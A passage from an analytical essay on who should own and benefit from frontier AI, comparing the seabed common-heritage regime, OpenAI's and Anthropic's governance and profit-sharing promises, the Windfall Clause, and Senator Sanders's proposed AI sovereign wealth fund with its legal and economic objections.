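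The seabed had no owner in 1967, so the declaration took nobody's property. A similar rule for existing models would take them from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments would have to decide whether to compensate those companies. The models are also stored on computers in particular countries and subject to those countries' laws, while the Area lies outside every country. Most frontier developers are in the United States, which has refused to join a common-heritage regime even for a seabed it doesn't claim.

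Technology transfer is a further difficulty, because in AI the technology is itself the resource. On the seabed, the resource is the ore and technology is only the means of reaching it, so the negotiators of 1994 could drop the compulsory sale of technology and still leave humanity with a resource to share. An AI treaty that left the weights and methods with their present owners could share revenue or guarantee access, but the models would not be common heritage in the sense of article 137. Transferring the weights and methods would require the kind of rule that industrial countries refused to accept for mining equipment.

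The comparison works better for AI that nobody has built yet. Superintelligence has no owner, and countries might agree that nobody may own it while they are still unsure who would build it first. Pardo also wanted to act early, before events took "an irreversible course". But investors have already put money into the companies that hope to build superintelligence, and those companies own the chips and know-how they would use. A treaty would also need a clear boundary between ordinary AI and superintelligence. Coastal states moved the seabed boundary in their favour even though it is a line on a chart. The boundary for AI would depend on tests of ability, which developers would have a strong incentive to dispute or manipulate.

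Common ownership would ease the pressure to race only if rivals believed that the winner would share the benefits. If a company can escape the agreement by turning to another country's law, as The Metals Company did with American law, its rivals have good reason to doubt that it would share.

The long wait for seabed mining is only weak evidence that a declaration can restrain a race. Nobody has yet mined the Area commercially, but the law was probably not the main reason. Mining proved much harder and less profitable than Mero predicted, so companies gave up little by waiting. Leading AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so waiting would cost them far more.

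## Company promises to build AI for everyone: OpenAI and Anthropic

The Metals Company could leave the seabed regime when another country's law suited it better. No treaty binds the developers of frontier AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily promised to build it for everyone's benefit and have written that promise into their legal structures. OpenAI has the longer record and has rebuilt its structure twice since 2015, each time to raise more money. This makes it a good test of whether a private body can hold AI in trust for everyone.

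### OpenAI's founding aim and its charter

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. They announced that it would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. Its researchers would publish their work, and it would share any patents with the world.

Competition was part of the plan from the start. In an email to Musk that May, which became public in a later lawsuit between them, Altman wrote that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

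In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter declaring that its main duty was to humanity. It was worried that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

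In the 2013 race model, this promise is close to ideal. A team that would gladly help its rival has almost no enmity towards it, so the leader can take full precautions without fear of losing its place. But the leader has to believe the promise, and OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to building advanced AI. OpenAI also left the details to case-by-case agreements.

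Anthropic would be an obvious candidate for such help. Its head, Dario Amodei, wrote most of the charter while he worked at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI has never announced that Anthropic or anyone else qualifies.

### A cap on profits

Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI wanted. Musk left its board in February 2018, and that December he told his former colleagues that OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to Google without far more money. He thought it needed billions of dollars a year.

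In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control, saying it would have to spend billions on computing and on attracting staff. Investors could earn a return of up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, which was 100 for the first investors. Anything above that limit would go to the non-profit.

An investor that put in $10 million, for example, could receive at most $1 billion in total. If its share of the profits came to $3 billion, it would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $2 billion. If its share came to $900 million, the non-profit would get nothing from that investment.

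The cap was meant for the extreme case in which OpenAI built AGI. The company argued that it would then create far more value than it owed its investors and staff, and that nearly all the excess would serve the public. OpenAI could also change the terms. In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would multiply it by about six in ten years.

### When the board used its power

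The non-profit's directors had no duty to make money for investors and could dismiss the head of the company. In November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares, pressed for his return. Nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board reinstated him after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

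Agafonow and Pérez (2026) compare OpenAI's arrangement of property rights with that of an ordinary non-profit corporation, and conclude that the rules designed to keep financial backers out of OpenAI's decisions had failed. The events of 2023 support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because the directors never fully explained their reasons and may have misjudged Altman. OpenAI's board had the legal right to choose who ran the company, but it could not have stopped the staff from leaving and rebuilding it elsewhere, and any board of this kind would face the same limit.

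### From a cap to a shareholding

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation. It said that large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares. In a letter to staff in May 2025, Altman also cited competition as a reason to remove the cap, saying it had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate but made less sense with many strong AI companies.

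The reorganisation of October 2025 gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, roughly 26% of the business. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The reorganisation's effect on the public's income depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In the simplified case below, investors put in $1 billion and their returns are capped at 100 times that amount.

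| Money to share out | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The stake is worth more than the cap if OpenAI does moderately well, but far less if it does spectacularly well. Each new round of investment makes the comparison less clear, because it raised the amount OpenAI would have owed investors before the cap took effect. If investors had put in $50 billion with an average cap of 20 times their investment, for example, they would have been entitled to the first $1 trillion. Still, spectacular success is the case that gives people reason to worry about private AGI, and OpenAI's old rule would have given the public most of the wealth in that case, while the new one gives most of it to shareholders.

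OpenAI's first version of the plan would also have ended the non-profit's control. The company dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities. Under the final terms, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. However, the foundation's and the company's boards had almost the same members when the new structure took effect, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

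Musk, who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, tried to undo the change in court. He sued in 2024, claiming OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and in May a jury found he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, so Musk lost without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise.

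OpenAI now plans to list its shares on the stock market in 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The foundation's share of the income will shrink whenever the company sells new stock, but the foundation controls the company through its right to appoint directors. The foundation has announced modest spending so far. Its $1 billion commitment in 2026 was less than 1% of the value of its stake, which OpenAI put at roughly $130 billion in October 2025.

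### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. Unlike OpenAI, their company was a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors from the start. The purpose in its 2021 certificate was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). The current wording is "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

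In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trust is supposed to have five members with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. At first it elected one of Anthropic's five directors. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, records that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. The trust now elects four of the seven directors.

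The trust cannot dismiss Amodei or any other Anthropic employee, a company spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. However, the directors it elects could dismiss him. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic too.

There are also doubts about how independently the trust will act. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that the trust was down to three members after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Neither member of the board's safety and risk committee is an AI researcher. They are Narasimhan and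 Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### What the prospectus gives the founders

Before a company lists its shares, it must publish a prospectus describing its finances and who controls it. Anthropic's prospectus confirms that the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The founders hold this share through a company called Founder LLC. The first confidential draft included no such share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

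According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast this vote. If they cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as everyone else's. The arrangement has no fixed end date but lapses once most of the founders have gone.

The founders control more than 50.1% of the votes because they also own ordinary shares. Financial Express reports that these shares give each founder another 1.6% of the total vote. Together, the seven can therefore cast about 61% of the votes. Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to Weinberg and Pau.

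The founders cannot vote on the four directors the trust elects, so in an ordinary disagreement the founders would win the shareholder votes and the trust's directors could win the board votes. But thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees receive special shares for this kind of decision, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's staff had no such votes in 2023 and could defeat the board only by threatening to leave.

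Anthropic justifies the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The stated aim is protection from shareholders, a need that competition helped create. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by mid-2026, and each sale of stock reduced the founders' stakes.

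The November listing raised a further $81.3 billion, the most of any stock-market debut, according to Chong's *'IPO and beyond'*. The 980 million shares on offer were about 7% of those outstanding, and small investors received less than a fifth of them, according to figures from the final prospectus on the comparison site Financer. Small investors therefore got under 1.5% of Anthropic and almost no influence over it.

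### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic made its most direct promise of income for the public on 18 October, a month before the listing. It said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The fund might give to charities, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic ruled out using the stake for lobbying or political donations.

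At the listing price, 5% of the company was worth about $55 billion, or $75 billion counting options and other shares Anthropic has promised to issue. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline, and the announced rule can be read in more than one way. If the company's value rises tenfold, the fund could reach 15% if each step is 50% above the last (five steps), or 41% if each step is 50% of the original baseline (18 steps). The board can also decline to add anything.

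Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will serve public purposes. Most of that is separate from the fund, including the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity and a scheme in which the company matches employees' donations. The founders and employees will largely choose their own causes, so the total is better described as large-scale philanthropy than as public ownership.

Scholars of philanthropy welcomed the money but had reservations about the fund's form, Boston 25 News reported. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns. An American private foundation must give away at least 5% of its endowment each year. Katherina Rosqueta of the University of Pennsylvania noted that a limited liability company is free of such rules, which gives its owner more latitude. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the form allows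 payments to individuals that a charity could not make, but puts them in a "gray area" because it is less clear how the public benefits. Such companies also have to disclose less.

Mittendorf saw the announcement as more a statement of intent than an immediate act. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was hopeful but found the plan too abstract to assess. In Anthropic's favour, the company cannot claim a tax deduction for the pledge until shares reach a public charity. Anthropic has also promised more details of the fund's governance and a regular report on its public benefit.

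The fund's shares will have no voting rights, according to thezvi. Even if Anthropic keeps the whole pledge, the public will gain some income but no control over the models or who may build them.

### The Windfall Clause

The fund depends on the value of one company's shares. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues added to the race model is a promise any AI developer could make. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Their version measures a company's profits as a share of world output and applies a higher rate as that share grows, as in an income tax.

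In one illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, the 20% bracket starts at $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $3 trillion would owe $360 billion on the $1.8 trillion in that bracket and $10.8 billion on the bracket below, for a total of about 12% of its profit.

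The main reason to think a company might sign the clause is that signing costs almost nothing at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues also expected it to win goodwill from employees and governments. But the public would get nothing from the clause for a long time, and might never get anything. Payments start only when a company's profit passes $120 billion a year, and Anthropic made an operating profit of about $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss in the third. A stake in the company has value much sooner, and that value can rise even while the company reports no profit.

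Companies can evade both forms. A company under a windfall clause could move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed. The board of a company with a benefit fund can leave most of the shares unsold. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a legal contract for this reason, but a contract helps only if somebody has the right and the will to enforce it against what might be the richest company in the world.

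### Who can sue and who can amend

The public has no such right for most of these promises. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation owe no legal duty to the people who are supposed to benefit from its public purpose. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors weigh that purpose against profit. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, that was about 24,100 shares. If they sued, a court would uphold almost any decision that was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not plainly unreasonable.

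| Promise | Who could enforce it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge to help a safer rival | Probably nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI |
| The OpenAI Foundation's control | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The foundation, under their supervision |
| Anthropic's public purpose | Shareholders with enough stock | The board together with a majority of votes, which the founders hold |
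| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Unclear until Anthropic publishes the terms | Probably Anthropic's board |
| A windfall clause | Whoever the contract names | The parties to the contract |

OpenAI's promise of non-profit control, which public officials could enforce, has the best record. OpenAI wanted to end that control but did not, largely because two attorneys general could have gone to court. The attorneys general did not preserve the profit cap, and they had no power to make OpenAI develop AI more slowly. Their authority came from OpenAI's origins as a charity, so they have no comparable authority over Anthropic, which was never one.

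The legal structures of both companies make a director who delays a profitable model for safety much less vulnerable to an investors' lawsuit than a director at an ordinary company. This is particularly true at Anthropic, which has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for safety reasons, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. But the law does far less to punish directors who break the company's promise than to protect those who keep it.

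It is hard to judge whether the two companies will keep their promises if doing so means losing the lead. OpenAI dropped its profit cap when rivals were raising more money, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Companies are probably more likely to keep a promise of income than a promise of restraint, because they can pay out money after winning the race but must hold back while they might still lose. But the winner could break even a promise of income if, as Bova and colleagues feared, it became too powerful for the courts to enforce it.

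### The companies' reply

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a developer has to be at the frontier to influence how AI turns out. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough, and that it had to be among the leaders in capability. Anthropic wants careful developers at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway. On this view, a change that keeps the company competitive serves the mission even if it weakens an earlier promise.

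There is some evidence that a leading company can influence its rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to its models, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. A small research group or charity could hardly have persuaded OpenAI so quickly. A leading company can also study the most capable models directly, and governments are more likely to listen to it.

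The argument can excuse any broken promise, because almost every promise that requires a sacrifice threatens a company's position. It also gives every company the same reason to keep going. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes using its AI to build better AI as central to its business in the prospectus, and expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. He also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. That may be sensible for one company, but a promise on those terms cannot slow the race until an outside authority can bind all the companies.

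## The Sanders bill: half the stock of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to decide how much of their wealth AI companies share, a decision OpenAI and Anthropic now make themselves. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the American public half the stock of every large AI company, along with the votes attached to those shares. An article in a Columbia University law journal inspired the plan, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*.

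### How the tax would work

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more for the Treasury, rather than hand over 50 existing ones. The Treasury would then hold half of the 200 shares. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. If a company underpaid, the Treasury would calculate a penalty using a 60% rate.

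The tax would cover any company with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is low for a bill aimed at the "largest" companies, since OpenAI's annualised revenue was a hundred times as high in 2025. A company whose AI revenue rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its stock.

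A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days after the bill became law to separate them, and only the AI part would pay the tax. The AI company could not share directors with businesses outside AI, lend to them or belong to one. Google would have to split off its models and AI data centres. Amazon would apparently have to give up its 14.6% of Anthropic, worth about $219 billion at the listing price. Ninety days is very little time for such a split. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies and took until January 1984 to do it.

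### Who would cast the votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own AI shares or join an AI company for five years after leaving. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the bill would not require them to maximise the fund's value. They would have to publish their votes every quarter.

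The commission would also choose directors for each company. In a speech to the Senate on 1 June, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on every board (*American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). The bill goes further by requiring the commission to take as many seats as its votes can win. American companies usually elect directors by a simple count of the votes cast, and some shareholders never vote, so an owner with half the votes could often fill every seat. The commission's directors could put public safety ahead of profit without fear of a shareholder lawsuit.

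Anthropic would be a difficult case because its founders and its trust hold special shares. The Treasury would be entitled to half of every class of stock, so Anthropic would presumably have to issue it a matching share for each special share. The bill does not specify what would happen if the Treasury and the original holders disagreed.

### Its chances in Congress

The Senate sent the bill, S. 4825, to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In August BillTrack50 (2026) listed no further action and no other sponsor. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

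Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends that month, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto it if it passed. A poll reported in *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* (Pearl, 2026) found broad support for this kind of plan, which may help the bill.

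But the fund may no longer be Sanders's priority. After the election, his *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough. Here's What We Must Do* urged Democrats to halt data centre construction, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In December he called AI a national emergency, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*.

### Would everyone get $1,000?

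The fund would begin with about $7 trillion in shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people if all of it went to direct payments.

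| Case | Average value of the fund | 5% payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,030 |
| Share prices halve in the middle of the year | $5.25 trillion | $263 billion | about $770 |
| Share prices stay at half for the whole year | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | about $515 |
| Only OpenAI and Anthropic pay the tax | $1.4 trillion | $69 billion | about $200 |

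The last row uses the two companies' November 2026 valuations. At those valuations, most of the $7 trillion would have to come from other businesses, such as the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud companies.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. According to Roll Call, Sanders expects the companies' dividends to fund the payments but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. Anthropic's part would be about $75 billion a year at its listing price, far more than its profits so far.

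If dividends fell short, the fund could pay less or sell shares. The bill prohibits only payouts that require a sale, which seems to leave the commission free to sell, though Roll Call reports that the fund would not be allowed to. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its 50% stake in each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years.

Sanders's office points out that the government would not bear the loss if the shares fell in value. That is true in the sense that it would have paid nothing for them, but families and public services that had come to rely on money from the shares would still have to manage without it.

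### What happens when a company sells more shares

AI companies raise much of their money by selling new shares, which would normally dilute the fund's stake. If the fund owned 100 of a company's 200 shares and the company sold 20 more to investors, the fund's stake would fall from half to about 45%. The bill prevents this by taxing every later issue of stock, including stock for employees. In this example, the company would have to give the fund another 20 shares, which would bring its stake back to half.

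Other shareholders would bear the cost. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion raises $100 billion from new investors and is then worth $1.1 trillion. The fund's half grows from $500 billion to $550 billion, although it has invested nothing. The new investors expect $100 billion of stock for their money, so the older private shareholders are left with $450 billion instead of $500 billion. They would break even only if the new money raised the company's value by $200 billion.

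The "one-time" tax would therefore also take half of all the money companies later raised by selling shares. They could avoid this by borrowing instead, because the bill taxes stock and not debt. But companies with large debts fail more easily, and they may be less willing to delay a product for safety reasons when they have interest to pay.

### Does everyone deserve a share of AI?

Sanders justifies the bill mainly by arguing that everyone helped to make AI. In his June speech he said that companies built it on humanity's books, music, research, computer code and even Reddit comments, without permission or payment. He compared this knowledge to oil, a public resource whose wealth the public should share. Dustin Guastella's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in Jacobin, similarly argues that the public built AI and should own it. The computer scientist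 Oren Etzioni, writing in GeekWire (2026), adds that AI grew out of decades of federally funded research.

The factual part of this argument is largely right. Without other people's writing, a language model would have nothing to learn from. But it would also be useless without chips and engineers, so showing that an input is essential doesn't establish how much its suppliers deserve, and nothing in the argument supports 50% in particular.

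The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* (2026) objects that everything people create draws on shared knowledge. A new medicine, for example, relies on centuries of chemistry, but few people think this gives the public half of every drug company. Sanders's supporters can reply that AI developers copied people's actual work on an enormous scale and now sell products that compete with some of those people. This is a real difference, but it mainly supports compensating writers and artists who lose income.

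Supporters could also accept the comparison and say that companies already pay for their use of society's inheritance through ordinary taxes. They would then need to explain why AI companies should pay so much more than others. The best answer is probably that AI might replace much of the work people rely on for income. That is a good reason to share the money, but it would apply even if the companies had written all the training data themselves.

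The comparison with oil has other weaknesses. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports the policy analyst Tad DeHaven's point that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Training a model on a novel also doesn't use up the novel, as burning oil does. And much of the $7 trillion would come from companies that make chips or run data centres. They profit from the AI boom, but the claim that they owe their products to everyone's writing is much weaker.

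### The rest of the world, and the authors

According to the bill's findings, AI draws on the knowledge of humanity and its wealth "must benefit humanity". But the payments would go only to people in the United States, about 4% of humanity. Split equally among everyone in the world, the $350 billion would come to about $43 each. The Law of the Sea Convention, by contrast, requires seabed mining to benefit humanity as a whole.

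Congress answers to American voters, which explains why an American senator would write a national bill. Other countries could tax their own AI companies, but most have no large ones. If American AI companies owe everyone whose work they used, the bill pays only a small fraction of those people. Congress could reduce this problem by reserving part of the payout for people abroad, but it would have to persuade Americans to accept smaller payments.

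Another objection is that copyright law is the proper remedy for authors whose work companies used without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. But the judge in that case had ruled that training a model on books was lawful in itself. Copyright also doesn't protect ideas, and suing over one forum comment would cost far more than the comment is worth.

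A public fund would be a reasonable way to share AI's wealth among Americans, and it avoids the need to trace each contribution. But it would compensate authors poorly, because a novelist would receive the same amount as someone who has never published anything and would still have to go to court for more.

The argument from collective knowledge may justify a payment, but it gives little support for public control, because people a company owes money to do not usually get to choose its directors. The case for giving the public votes is stronger if it rests on the risks that AI companies impose on everyone, including people whose work they never used.

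### A tax or a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that Sanders's plan would violate this rule. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) quotes his view that seizing half the stock is "a pretty obvious case of confiscation", even if Congress calls it a tax. If the courts agreed, the government might owe shareholders about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year.

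LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* replies that a government may collect taxes in goods instead of money. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to take oyster shells from packers as a tax, and the state used the shells to restore the oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay. The case supports the form of Sanders's tax more than its size or the votes that come with the stock, because Maryland took a tenth of the packers' empty shells and did not become part-owner of their companies.

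A more recent case favours Somin. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken raisin growers' property by making them set aside part of their crop, which in one year was 47%. But that programme was meant to support raisin prices and was not a tax. Courts give Congress much more freedom when it taxes, and they seldom strike down a tax merely because it is high.

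The bill calls the levy an "excise tax" on AI activity, probably in part because the Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax on property among the states by population. That requirement would make a tax like this unworkable, whereas an excise only has to follow the same rules across the country. Opponents would point out that the amount depends on how much stock a company has, not on how much AI work it does. They would also argue that issuing new shares takes just as much from existing owners as transferring old ones.

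Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* addresses fairness instead. It argues that if AI is going to destroy as many jobs as some executives predict, those executives can hardly complain when the public takes a share of their companies. This is a fair reply to the executives, but it would not help the government in court. The legal outcome is uncertain, but the voting rights that come with the stock are probably the weakest point in the government's case, because an ordinary tax gives the government money but no permanent say in how a company is run.

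### Would the companies leave?

In Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), critics said the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill addresses the simplest way to leave, which is for a company to change its legal home but carry on much as before. The United States would still treat the company as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed mainly in the country along with at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets or income. An exception covers companies that do substantial business in their new home country.

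These rules would make it hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to escape without moving a large part of the business, but they would do much less to keep new companies in the United States. A founder choosing between San Francisco and London would know that an American company would lose half its stock as soon as its AI revenue passed $200 million. Investors might also put their money into other industries. A tax on existing wealth does less harm to investment if people believe it will never be repeated, but this one would apply again whenever a company sold more shares.

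### When the regulator is also an owner

The government regulates AI companies, investigates them and buys their products. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that if it also owned half their stock, officials might hesitate to enforce rules that lowered the stock's value. They also fear that the government could use its ownership to restrict what chatbots tell people or to obtain users' data.

Etzioni compares the plan to the 1998 settlement between 46 American states and tobacco companies. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, and the states came to depend on the money. They now spend about three cents of every tobacco dollar on the anti-smoking programmes the money was meant to support. Etzioni opposes public stakes in AI, but if Congress creates one, he wants the law to set an end date. The government would collect dividends for 10 or 15 years and sell its shares on a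 published schedule.

A deadline for selling the stock would limit the conflict of interest, and the fund could use the proceeds to buy shares in other industries. That would make it more like an ordinary sovereign wealth fund. *Liberals Must Oppose Nationalizing AI* (Ritz, 2026) notes that such funds take small stakes in many companies. But selling $7 trillion of stock in ten years would mean $700 billion a year, more than eight times what Anthropic raised in its record listing. Congress would also have to decide years in advance when the public would give up its votes, and that might turn out to be just when AI was becoming most dangerous.

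The data scientist Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) share the senator's aims in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, but would use separate policies to raise money and to influence the industry. They would raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use. To influence the industry, they would have governments build their own AI models, which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. They argue that owning shares would encourage the government to promote whatever raised share prices. They point to Norway, whose large holdings in oil companies have not made those companies greener and, in their view, have held back its climate policy.

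Taxes would not entirely remove this problem. The tobacco settlement gave the states cash rather than shares in the companies, yet they still came to depend on the money. A government that taxed data centres' energy would have a financial reason to want more data centres. But it would not sit on the companies' boards, and it could change the tax rate without buying or selling shares.

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the left that the purpose of AI is to make labour cheaper, and that public ownership would not change this. Bernie Sanders's answer is that the commission could block decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. However, the companies that buy AI, not its developers, usually decide whether to replace workers. The commission could stop a developer from selling them a product, but this would reduce the income that pays for everybody's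 dividend.

### One owner for every American rival

An investor who owns shares only in OpenAI gains when OpenAI takes a customer from Anthropic. The fund would own half of each company, so it would lose on one what it gained on the other. It would make more money if the two companies competed less.

Economists call this common ownership, and the best-known evidence comes from airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, estimates that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher because the same large investment firms owned shares in competing airlines. High fares might have attracted those investors, so the paper also examines BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares. Fares still rose more on routes where the overlap in ownership grew more.

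Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The earlier study's measure of common ownership depends partly on each airline's share of the passengers on a route, and they found that these market shares, not ownership, explained the link with prices. The earlier result also depended on assumptions about who controlled bankrupt airlines. Other critics doubt that an investor with perhaps 5% of the stock could get an airline to raise its fares.

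The doubt about small investors would not apply to a fund with half the votes and its own directors. The formula in the airline study gives some idea of how strong the fund's influence might be. In that formula, the weight company A's managers give to company B's profits is one sum divided by another. The first adds up each shareholder's votes in A multiplied by its stake in B, and the second adds up each shareholder's votes in A multiplied by its stake in A.

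If the fund owns half of both companies and one private investor owns the rest of A but none of B, the weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. If thousands of small investors own the rest of A, the weight is close to 1, and A's managers would value B's profits almost as much as A's. This assumes that managers serve shareholders in proportion to their votes, which is the point in dispute.

Weaker competition is normally bad for customers, and the American Action Forum fears it would mean fewer new products. In the 2013 race model, however, weaker competition makes the leader more careful. Public directors who didn't mind which company won might reduce each company's enmity, and halving that enmity could double the leader's safety level.

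But the bill might make this illegal. It forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, their "competitive conduct". If the commission made OpenAI and Anthropic both delay their next models by six months, it would arguably break this rule. It could tell only one of them to wait, but the other might go ahead.

The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the fund's directors would pursue the same goals at every company. If it is right, the commission could slow the race, but it could also let prices rise. Congress could solve part of the problem by allowing coordination only on safety. The courts would then have to decide whether a delay was a safety measure or a way to protect profits.

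### Rivals abroad and a stake in winning

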